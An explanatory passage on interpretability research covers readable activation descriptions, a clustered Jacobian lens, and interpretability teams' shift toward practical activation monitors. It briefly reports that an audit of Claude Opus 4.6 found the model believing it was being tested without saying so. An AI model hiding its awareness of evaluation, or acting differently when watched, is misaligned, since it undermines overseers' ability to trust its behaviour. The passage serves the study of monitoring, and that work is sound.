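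Because the code is a readable description, nobody has to name thousands of entries. But the training rewards only reconstruction, so a description can be partly wrong and still help the second copy of the model rebuild the vector. The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. An image classifier can't produce text, so applying the idea to one would require a separate language model trained to interpret its activations.

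The Jacobian lens is a simpler way to read out the concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers. It applies one linear map per layer, averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping each layer's activations into clusters and fitting a separate map to each cluster. They combined the maps using learned weights, which mostly discarded clusters that gave poor readings.

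These tools are part of a wider change in aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long tried to break networks down into readable parts and explain how the parts work together. The team now favours work that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
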